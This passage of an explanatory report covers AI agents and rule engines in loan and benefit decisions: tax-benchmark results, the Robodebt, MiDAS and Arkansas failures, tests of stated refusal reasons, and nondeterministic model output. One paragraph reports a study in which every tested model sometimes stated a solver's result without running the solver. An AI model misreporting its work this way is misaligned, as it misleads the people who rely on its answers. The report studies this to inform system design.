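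Bae compared the program's results with the status that listed companies had reported in 10,901 annual records. The two matched in 83% to 86% of cases without the transitional provision and in 89% to 90% with it. Some of the remaining differences may be the companies' mistakes. But a program without the provision could have refused a subsidy in 2017 because "revenue exceeds the ceiling". That reason would have been clear and would have accurately described how the code reached its result, but it would have been legally wrong.

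Language models can help write the code, but it needs checking. *From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models* (Graus, 2026) compared GPT-5.1's code with 95 official rule models from a Dutch government website where people check whether they need an environmental permit. One official model determines whether someone must notify the authorities about a wind turbine, based on facts such as the rotor's diameter and whether the turbine is in the North Sea. GPT-5.1 wrote its own versions from the legal text, with step-by-step reasoning switched off. On average, they gave the same result as the official models in only 51% to 53% of test scenarios. Telling GPT-5.1 which inputs and outputs the official model used made its versions more similar in structure, but a similar structure didn't guarantee the same results.

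*AI-Powered Rules as Code* (Digital Government Hub, March 2025) describes four experiments on food assistance and Medicaid by researchers at Georgetown University's Beeck Center and Massive Data Institute. In one, they asked GPT-4o to fill in a template of food assistance rules for three states. From memory, it got none of the income and asset limits right. When the researchers gave it passages from the states' policy manuals, it got nearly every category entirely right. One exception was Georgia's certification period. The researchers' policy documents lacked the relevant information, and GPT-4o gave a wrong value.

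Writing working software was harder. The researchers asked GPT-4o for a program to determine who had to register for work in Georgia. Detailed instructions produced the best program, but its output was only partly correct. When they split the task into steps, errors carried over from one step to the next. One draft exempted every caretaker, although the policy exempted only those caring for a young child or an incapacitated person. Newer models probably do better than GPT-4o, but an agency would still have to check their code against the law.

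A person has to do this work once for each change in the law. An error in the rules affects everyone they apply to, while the agent's reading errors vary from file to file. The best protection is to test the rules against real cases decided by someone other than the code's author. If the author also writes the expected answers, any misreading of the law will appear in both the code and the answers.

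### Pairing language models with rule engines

Most experiments that join a language model to a rule engine use SARA, a benchmark based on nine edited sections of the US tax code. It has 376 invented cases, 100 with a question about how much tax someone owes and the rest with a yes-or-no question. SARA also includes a handwritten translation of the law and the cases into Prolog, a programming language built from facts and logical rules. The Prolog version answers every question correctly, according to *Can GPT-3 Perform Statutory Reasoning?* (2023). This leaves researchers to test whether a model can turn a written case into the facts the program needs.

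*Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) compared three methods on the 100 tax calculations. A model could calculate the tax itself, translate both the law and the case into Prolog, or translate only the case, with five similar cases as examples, and rely on the handwritten rules. If the program failed to run, this counted as declining to answer.

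The researchers also estimated what each method would cost a firm that had to pay for its mistakes. If the system overstated the tax, the firm paid the whole excess. If it understated the tax, the firm paid a penalty of 20% of the shortfall, but only if the shortfall exceeded both $5,000 and 10% of the tax. Each unanswered case cost $270, the average amount an American spends to file taxes.

| Method | Correct | Wrong | Unanswered | Average cost per case |
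|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send every case to a professional | 0 | 0 | 100 | $270.00 |
| GPT-5 calculates the tax | 76 | 24 | 0 | $299.11 |
| GPT-5 translates the law and the case | 53 | 13 | 34 | $122.72 |
| GPT-5 translates the case, with handwritten rules | 86 | 9 | 5 | $15.78 |
| The same, run twice and accepted only if both agree | 84 | 6 | 10 | $29.28 |
| GPT-4.1 calculates the tax | 48 | 52 | 0 | $532.84 |
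| GPT-4.1 translates the case, with handwritten rules | 87 | 8 | 5 | $247.99 |

Handwritten rules made both models much more accurate and GPT-5 far cheaper, though the figures leave out the cost of writing the rules. Of the $15.78 cost per case, $13.50 came from unanswered cases and only $2.28 from wrong answers. Running GPT-5 twice removed three wrong answers but left the cost of errors at $2.28, so those three had cost nothing. GPT-4.1 got one more case right than GPT-5, but its estimated cost was about 16 times as high because some of its errors were large. That estimate is very uncertain because it rests on eight mistakes.

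When the researchers accepted GPT-4.1's answer only if its own calculation matched the result from the handwritten rules, the system made no mistakes but left 53 of the 100 cases unanswered. A benefits office could use such a system if it had staff to handle the unanswered claims. The office couldn't treat an unanswered claim as a refusal, because a program that fails to run gives no reason for turning anyone down.

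In newer tests, engines still helped with calculations. Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoners or Translators?*, found that Gemini 3 Pro calculated the exact tax in 81% of cases by itself and in 88% when it translated the cases for an engine that applied handwritten rules. GPT-4o improved from 10% to 82% with the engine. But Gemini 3 Pro did better on yes-or-no questions without the engine, scoring 95% against 87%.

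Some of that success may come from memorisation. When the researchers tested whether models could recognise SARA's original wording, Gemini 3 Pro scored at least 90% after an adjustment for guessing. They then changed the numbers in both the rules and the cases. GPT-5's accuracy on yes-or-no questions involving numbers fell from 98% to 73% when it answered directly but stayed at 95% with the engine. The false statements in the new cases differed from the correct tax by only 1% to 5%, which may explain part of the fall. Lenders and benefits offices change their thresholds regularly, so they need a system that applies the new figure rather than a memorised one.

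For questions that needed no calculation, such as whether someone counts as a dependant, direct answers remained more accurate than the engine's even when the researchers reworded the cases. Some meaning seems to be lost when a model translates a family's circumstances into a fixed set of terms.

Researchers also measure accuracy in ways that wouldn't satisfy an applicant. *On Verifiable Legal Reasoning* (2025) tested a system in which several agents build a formal version of the law and apply it. Kordjamshidi and colleagues report that 78% to 88% of its answers were within 10% of the correct tax, depending on the model. A benefits office's letter demanding repayment of $1,080 would pass that test even if the correct amount were $1,000.

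Including an engine in the design doesn't guarantee that the answer came from it. In *Know Your Limits*, Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) had models translate contract clauses into logic and then use a solver to decide what followed from them. All five models sometimes reported a result without running the solver. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 83.0% this way, compared with 74.5% when the researchers ran the solver themselves, so accuracy alone wouldn't have revealed the problem. A builder can prevent it by having ordinary code, not the model, run the engine and store the result.

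The strongest evidence against letting an agent apply complicated rules comes from a company that sells a rule engine. *Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) tested rules with nested exceptions, where a requirement has an exemption and something else can cancel that exemption. In March 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 gave the right answer in 61 of 68 scenarios from an invented law on spacecraft. When the researchers ran each of the seven missed scenarios ten more times, it was wrong every time. A prompt that warned the model about exemptions reduced wrongful refusals from seven to four but caused 20 wrongful approvals.

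By April most of these errors had disappeared, although the model's name hadn't changed. An agency that had tested the model in March would have been using a system that behaved differently a month later. The company's engine matched the expected answers in all 225 benchmark scenarios, but it was certain to match them because it was running the rules that defined them. The result isn't evidence that those rules would match a real statute.

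### When fixed rules gave people bad reasons

Public authorities used fixed rules to make harmful decisions long before they had language models. Some of the worst cases came from benefits systems in Australia, Michigan and Arkansas. Earnest's knock-out rule on immigration status was a private-sector example.

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, compared the income that benefit recipients had reported each fortnight with their annual income in tax records. Unless a recipient supplied other evidence, the system spread her annual income evenly over the year's 26 fortnights. Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, A$26,000 in total, and then lost her job and claimed benefits. The system would treat her as having earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those when she was on benefits and reported no income.

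That arithmetic is easy to follow, but the law based benefits on what people actually earned each fortnight. In 2021 the Federal Court of Australia found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it.

In October 2013, Michigan began using a system called MiDAS to detect unemployment fraud. It looked for differences between what claimants and employers had reported, and it too could spread earnings over weeks in which a person hadn't worked. The system then sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account that she had stopped checking. If she didn't reply within ten days, it could issue a finding of fraud without staff review, and the penalty was four times the amount in dispute. The state later reviewed 22,427 of these automatic findings and reversed 93% of them. The system had falsely accused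 about 40,000 people by the time the state stopped the practice in 2015, and in 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle a lawsuit.

Fraud requires intent, and the rule treated a failure to reply as proof of intent. It made no distinction between claimants who did not reply because they were dishonest, because they had moved, or because they had found a job and no longer used the account.

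In 2016 Arkansas began using an algorithm to set the hours of home care for people with disabilities. A nurse interviewed each person, and the software used about 60 of the answers to place the person in a group with a fixed number of hours. Researchers had based the groups partly on data about how much care people used, but the software assigned people to them by fixed rules. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, had her care reduced from 56 hours a week to 32, and the nurse couldn't tell her why.

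A lawsuit later revealed that the software's developer had coded cerebral palsy incorrectly. The error affected hundreds of people, mostly by reducing their hours. The software had also left out diabetes. In 2018 a state court barred Arkansas from using the algorithm because the state hadn't given the public proper notice of the change.

The causes were an unlawful assumption in Australia, an unjustified inference in Michigan, and a programming mistake in Arkansas. All of these systems could have given the same output every time without becoming any fairer. But faithful explanations might have exposed the problems much sooner. An Australian recipient could have objected if told, "We have assumed that you earned the same amount every fortnight." A Michigan claimant could have responded if told, "We decided that you committed fraud because you did not return our questionnaire." The duty to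 explain therefore helps people challenge bad rules as much as it helps them challenge learned models.

### Standards that resist coding

Many laws use words such as "reasonable", "suitable" or "good cause" because legislators can't list every situation in advance. Legal theorists call this open texture. *A Dataset for Statutory Reasoning in Tax Law Entailment and Question Answering* (2020) notes that open texture makes it hard for a computer to tell whether a provision applies.

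Suppose a law denies unemployment benefit to anyone who left a job "without good cause". An agency could write a rule that accepts only illness, unpaid wages and unsafe conditions. A woman then applies after leaving her job because the only bus to her workplace stopped running. The agency follows the rule and refuses her because her cause isn't on the list. That explanation describes the rule accurately, but nobody has considered whether her cause was good, which is the test the law sets.

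Adding transport problems to the list would help her but not the next person with an unexpected reason. Bae found a similar limit in German rules under which hospitals must expect to perform a minimum number of certain procedures. Insurers can reject a hospital's forecast if they have "justified substantial doubts" about it, a judgement that is harder to code than the minimum. The share of hospital sites below the minimum that remained entitled to perform the procedures rose from 34% to 64%, so a program that checked only the minimum would have got many of them wrong.

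Bae cites research in which coders with legal training produced different coded versions of the Australian Copyright Act unless they first agreed on the key terms. Agreeing on terms makes a system consistent, but it also settles a legal question that a court might answer differently. *Executable Governance for AI* (2025), which presents a tool for turning policy documents into rules, warns that ambiguous wording can lead to incomplete or incorrect rules.

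Ordinary wording causes trouble too, because lawyers leave obvious assumptions unstated. Wang and colleagues relabelled 400 examples from real confidentiality agreements according to strict logic. In 89, the original label was that a clause supported or contradicted a statement, but strict logic left the question open. For example, one clause covered all information "regardless of the way or form in which it is disclosed". Most readers would take that to include spoken information, but a solver can't draw that conclusion unless someone adds a rule that speech is a form of disclosure.

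Prolog ordinarily treats anything it can't prove as false, so a missing assumption or document can lead to a refusal. An engine that instead returns "can't tell" and refers the case to a person is safer, though staff will have more cases to review.

If the agent reads the woman's letter and enters "good cause: no", it has made the only difficult decision, even though the rule engine formally refuses the benefit. The engine applies the rule that people without good cause get no benefit, so its stated reason merely repeats the agent's conclusion. A builder can find fields that require judgement by giving the same 50 files to two experienced clerks. If they nearly always enter the same employment dates but disagree about good cause in 15 files, the dates are facts the agent can extract, while good cause is a judgement that needs its own explanation.

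### When each design is the better choice

Having an agent gather the facts and a rule engine apply the rules works best when the law or policy already states its test in figures or listed facts. The facts should be few, and the lender or agency should be able to check them against a second source and print them in the decision letter. A benefit with an income ceiling and a residence requirement is a good fit. Finnish law also requires written rules when an authority fully automates a decision.

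A learned score is the better choice when the decision depends on a prediction and the organisation has enough past outcomes to test it. For example, a lender has to estimate a borrower's risk of default because no statute sets it, and a handwritten limit might refuse many people who would have repaid. A readable scorecard is preferable if it predicts about as well as a complex model. Knock-out rules can still handle the few facts that should settle a case by themselves, provided somebody checks that the rules are lawful.

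Letting an agent decide within limits makes sense when files vary too much to reduce to a list of fields and a mistaken approval costs little to correct. For example, an agent could approve claims for damaged luggage up to $200 each and pass the rest to staff. It is a poor design for refusing loans, jobs or benefits, because the rules explain the outcome only in the cases they stop, and the agent decides the others.

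When the law requires judgement or the consequences are serious, a person should decide, and the agent should find the relevant documents and point out conflicts between them. This works only if the person has time to consider each case. If an agent produces 400 recommendations a week and a careful review takes 20 minutes, the office needs about 133 hours of review a week, or more than three full-time reviewers. If the office assigns only one, the agent will in practice decide most of the cases.

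## Testing the stated reasons and keeping the record

Whichever design a lender chooses, it should test its refusal letters before release and repeat the tests afterwards. The reviewer starts with a random sample of refusals and compares the figures the agent used with the applicants' documents. The tests that follow can't replace this step, because they compare a letter with the system's behaviour, not the facts. The letter in the car-loan case would pass them even though its income figure was wrong.

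### Replacing the named factors

The reviewer first changes every factor listed in the letter to its value for an applicant the lender only just approved. For a scoring model, that value can be the average among applicants just above the pass mark. For an agent, the reviewer has to edit every document that mentions the factor, then run the original and edited files several times each.

If the refusal becomes an approval, the named factors made the difference, but the letter may still be true if the refusal stands. On the four-factor scorecard, for example, removing the applicant's two largest shortfalls relative to applicants who barely passed still left her at 580, below the pass mark of 600.

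Such results are common with complex models. In the FinRegLab tests described earlier, improving the four factors the best tool chose reversed only 15% of refusals. Blattner, Stark and colleagues suggest in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2023) that some applicants were far from the threshold, and that four factors among hundreds can't change a prediction much.

When a refusal stands, the reviewer therefore needs a benchmark. Blattner and colleagues also changed stand-ins, the factors most closely correlated with the named ones, to see whether they did as well. On the complex models, the factors named by the best Shapley tools beat the stand-ins in every comparison, while those named by LIME did so in only 56%. If the stand-ins do as well as the named factors, the lender's method is probably picking the wrong reasons, and the lender should fix it before sending more letters.

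### Changing everything else

The reviewer then does the reverse, leaving the named factors alone and giving all the others their just-approved values. If the refusal holds, the named factors were enough to cause it. Researchers call the two measures comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Adapted from the definitions that Shanklin and colleagues set out, they are:

comprehensiveness = s(file) − s(file with the named factors replaced)

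sufficiency = s(file) − s(file with everything else replaced)

Here s is how strongly the system favours refusal, such as the share of runs that end in one. A good explanation scores high on comprehensiveness and low on sufficiency. Suppose an agent refused a man a $9,000 loan. Changing his irregular income to a steady one lowered the refusals only from 27 of 30 runs to 26, so "irregular income" scores 0.03 for comprehensiveness. Removing his payments to a bookmaker lowered the refusals from 27 to 4, so those payments score 0.77.

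| Named factors replaced | Everything else replaced | Likely meaning | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | Still refused | The named factors were necessary and sufficient | Keep the reasons |
| Approved | Approved | The named factors count only in combination with something else | Find the other factor and name both |
| Still refused | Still refused | Other factors would also have led to refusal | Check whether the letter omits a principal reason |
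| Still refused | Approved | The named factors mattered little | Replace the reasons and look for the same fault in other letters |

Replacing everything else is an easy test to pass if the reference applicant was barely approved. On the scorecard, just-passing applicants average 610 points, so any shortfall of more than 10 points from that average leads to refusal. A letter that named only time in job, where the applicant was 20 points short, would pass the test even though she was 50 points short on card use. The reviewer should therefore also improve the unnamed factors one at a time. If improving one of them raises her score more than improving a named factor does, the letter has probably left out a principal reason.

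When an agent reads whole files, the reviewer must also search for factors that nobody has listed, and a single search can miss some. Arcuschin and colleagues repeated their automated search five times on one model's loan decisions. It found an effect of gender every time and an effect of formal tone four times, but an effect of minority ethnicity only twice. Even five independent searches will all miss an effect about 8% of the time if each has a 40% chance of finding it.

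### How many refusals to test

Suppose a reviewer tests 300 refusals and every letter passes. The true failure rate could still be above zero, because a random sample can miss rare failures. The highest rate p that is compatible with this result at 95% confidence satisfies:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.01

A lender that refuses 20,000 people a year could therefore be sending about 200 false letters. When a sample has no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3 divided by the sample size, so ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 letters. A single failure among the 300 raises the upper limit to about 1.6%.

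The limit applies to refusals as a whole, so it can hide a problem in a small group. If only 15 of the 300 applicants had two employers, the failure rate in that group could still be as high as 18% even if all 15 letters passed. A lender that knows its agent makes more errors on applicants with two employers should sample those files separately.

The number of runs per file is a separate choice. Twenty runs of each version are enough to detect a fall from 17 refusals to 4, but not to reliably distinguish 17 from 14. Testing 300 files this way, with the original and two altered versions of each, takes 18,000 runs.

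### Running the same file again

The reviewer should also run each sampled file many times unchanged. Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, did this with a task much like reading a loan file. Models had to decide whether documents about blood glucose meters met a requirement, give a reason, and quote their evidence. Suzuki sent 70 identical requests to 14 commercial deployments (each a model reached through a particular provider's service) five times a day on two days.

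The conclusion changed for at least one request in 12 of the 14 deployments. In one case, Claude Opus 5.5 had to check whether a study used at least two meters and enough measurements. It answered "Satisfied" in one run and "Not satisfied" in another, citing different studies in the same document. In the other three runs that day, it answered that it could not tell.

The cited passages changed more often than the conclusions. On the first day, Claude Opus 5.5, accessed through Anthropic's own service, changed its conclusion on 11 of the 70 requests and cited different passages on 23. A lender that checks only whether a refusal stays the same could therefore miss changes in the reasons for it.

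Stable overall results don't show that individuals get stable treatment. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) reports two runs of GPT-5.4 screening the same 1,131 records for a research review. The runs had similar overall accuracy but disagreed on 94 records. Similarly, a lender's approval rate could stay the same from week to week while different people got the loans.

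### Why the most deterministic setting still varies

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A setting called temperature controls how randomly it chooses among the likely tokens. At temperature 0 it always chooses the most likely one, so its output should be the same every time. Eight of Suzuki's 14 deployments did not allow temperature 0, and output can vary even at that setting.

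Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, traced the main cause of varying outputs for the same input to how servers group requests. The grouping can change the order in which a computer adds numbers, and because the computer rounds as it adds, the order can affect the total. If a computer keeps three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

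A server processes several customers' requests in a batch, and it may add numbers in a different order depending on the size of the batch. The resulting difference in the sums is usually too small to matter. But if two tokens are almost equally likely, it can change which one the model picks, and everything the model writes afterwards may then differ. An applicant's result can therefore depend on how many other people are using the server.

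Thinking Machines Lab asked a large Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the researchers made the server add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, the fix raised the time for 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 42.

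Later fixes have reduced the cost:

- LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% for a faster version of the same method. It also made random sampling repeatable, by giving each request a fixed seed.
- Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, found that the method slowed every request in a batch even if only one needed a repeatable answer. In their test, the server's output fell by 56%. Their system writes text in the ordinary way, rechecks it in fixed-size groups, and redoes anything that differs.
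- Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CoRun*, process each prompt alone and then pad every batch to the same size. Their servers handled 15% to 324% more work than with the original type of fix.
- Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026), in *BlockLock*, keep the layout of the batch fixed for the requests that need protection, which added only 0.5% to 0.8% to the time of ordinary batching.

Suzuki tested the effect by sending the 70 requests to an open-weight model from eight senders at once. With the fix on, the model produced 350 outputs, and those for the same request were always identical. Without it, the wording varied on 58 requests and the conclusion on 5. The fix made the run 18% longer, so the extra time is a weak excuse for a lender that runs its own model.

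But these guarantees hold only for a fixed set of hardware and software, and a lender that rents a model usually can't see either. Other parts of an agent can vary too. When Suzuki turned the fix off for the software that reads scanned pages, the extracted text changed for 13 of 42 documents before the language model saw it. Qi and colleagues found that changing the batch altered the tool request a model wrote in 2 of 188 cases. In a lending agent, a change like that could make it search the wrong database.

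### Refused in 17 runs out of 20

Suppose an agent refuses a woman's loan application in 17 of 20 runs, including the one that decided her case. Her letter gives her debts as the reason, and the replacement tests support it. That reason is then true of the deciding run, but the decision may still be arbitrary, because the agent approved the same file in the other 3 runs. With so few runs, the agent's true refusal rate could be anywhere from about 62% to 97%.

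An accurate letter would probably satisfy the US notice duty, but it wouldn't answer a complaint of inconsistent treatment like the one against Earnest.

The lender should look at the three approvals first. In the car-loan case, they might be the only runs in which the agent opened the payslips from the second job. If so, the approvals are right and the 17 refusals are wrong, and the lender should fix how the agent reads documents and decide again. If the agent used the same figures in all 20 runs and only its judgement varied, the case is close, and a person should decide it.

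Taking a majority vote among several runs makes the result more consistent but doesn't solve the problem, because the vote would also repeat the error about the payslips. If the agent refuses 85% of the time, a vote of five runs will refuse about 97% of the time. A lender that does use votes should fix the number of runs in advance, so that nobody can keep rerunning a file until they get the answer they want. It should also give only reasons that hold across the refusals, since no single run made the decision.

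Much of the variation may come from close cases. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports a test of a model that estimates the probability that an answer meets a marking criterion. When the model judged one set of answers five times, about 3% of its verdicts changed at least once, all in cases where the average probability was between 0.4 and 0.6. A lender could check whether its own agent's decisions vary in the same way and, if they do, use a similar range to pick files for human review.

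If the lender has set up its agent so that the same input always produces the same decision, the reviewer can look for close cases by making changes that should not matter, such as reordering the pages or renaming the files. A decision that changes as a result is just as arbitrary as one that varies from run to run.

### Checking the wording with a lay reader

A true reason can still be useless if it is vague or hard to follow. The reviewer should check that the letter names the specific factor tested earlier, not a broader category. This matters most for complex models, because several hundred factors have to fit into a few standard phrases. Blattner and colleagues warn that condensing the factors this way may lose more information with complex models than with simple ones.

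People outside the lender should then read the letter without seeing the file and answer four questions. What did the lender decide? What counted most against the applicant? Which figure would you check, and against which document? What would have had to be different for the decision to change? If several readers get the same question wrong, the lender should rewrite the letter and test the reasons again, since rewording can accidentally change the reasons given.

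There is little research on how recipients understand such reasons. *From Philosophy to Interfaces* (2021) randomly assigned people to one of two versions of a web page telling an invented customer, John, that a bank had refused his loan because of a neural network's output. Both versions named factors outside the acceptable range, and one added a tool for exploring the explanation. When people were asked what the system had decided, a common wrong answer was the system's name. The group without the tool did well overall, but many of its members searched the web, which was allowed, so their scores don't show that the page was clear by itself.

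Other studies measure which explanations people prefer. In *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI* (2026), people compared two pieces of feedback on a loan decision and tended to find the one that added a "because" more useful. One sample told a 57-year-old that the bank would have refused even a much smaller loan because of her age. Readers may well find that informative, but a US lender that sent it could be admitting to unlawful discrimination, so reader preference can't replace a legal check.

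Experts also disagree about which explanations help. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a focus study of credit explanations under the GDPR, some participants valued statements of what would have changed the decision because a customer could use them to check that her data was correct. Others found that such statements revealed little about the algorithm, especially if the customer couldn't make the necessary change.

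Cheon and colleagues found that even clear reasons may give an applicant no route to approval. Advice can also have side effects that testing a single factor would miss. Blattner and colleagues point out that someone told to reduce her card balances might take out a personal loan to do it, which could cancel much of the benefit. If a letter recommends an action, the reviewer should test all the changes that action is likely to cause.

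### Reproducing a decision and proving what happened

Running a file again shows only what the system does now, so a lender needs a record made at the time of the decision. It needs the record even if its system is perfectly repeatable, because someone may have changed a document or a rule since then. If the woman whom the system refused in 17 of 20 runs appeals and a new run approves her, that doesn't show that the first run approved her too.

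Reproducing a model's output exactly is possible but difficult. Suzuki built a system that gave identical results at every stage for 776 assessments, including after interruptions, on a later day and on another machine with the same model of graphics processor. Changing the processor model or the server's scheduling settings changed the output. A lender that rents its AI model has less control over these conditions. One Gemini model gave the same conclusions in all five runs on each day, but its conclusions on one or two requests differed between days, even though the model's name stayed the same.

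For each decision, the lender should store the following for as long as the relevant law requires:

| Record | What to keep | What it can settle |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The files as the applicant sent them, and the text that software extracted from them | Whether an error was in the document or in the reading |
| Documents retrieved | The passages and policy pages that the agent's searches returned | Whether it saw the right version |
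| Tool calls | Each request to a database or calculator, the answer and the time | What a live credit database contained that day |
| Model version | The exact version, the provider's service and settings such as temperature and seed | Whether a later run uses the same system |
| Prompts | The full instructions, including notes the agent kept from earlier cases | Whether an instruction affected the result |
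| Rule version | The rules, cut-offs and reason codes in force | Which limit applied |
| Output and reasons sent | The agent's written reasoning, the decision, any changes by staff and the letter itself | Whether the applicant received the reasons that the lender tested |

The record of a decision needs to include the model's exact version as well as its brand name. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* reports that its main runs used the "latest" version of a model without recording which version that was. To identify it, the researchers could rely only on a separate test from the same day, which did record the version. A lender that made the same mistake might be unable to show which model it had used to refuse someone.

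The record also has to be hard to alter. The lender can store a hash of each file, a short code calculated from the file's contents that changes if anyone edits the file. If each new entry also includes the previous entry's hash, someone who alters an old letter would have to recalculate every later entry to hide the change. Copies of the hashes kept outside the lender's control would reveal that recalculation.

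The lender should keep the test results in the same archive, next to the version that the reviewer tested. It should rerun the tests whenever it changes the model, the prompts or the rules. If it rents the model, it should also rerun them at regular intervals, because the provider may change how the model runs without telling anyone.
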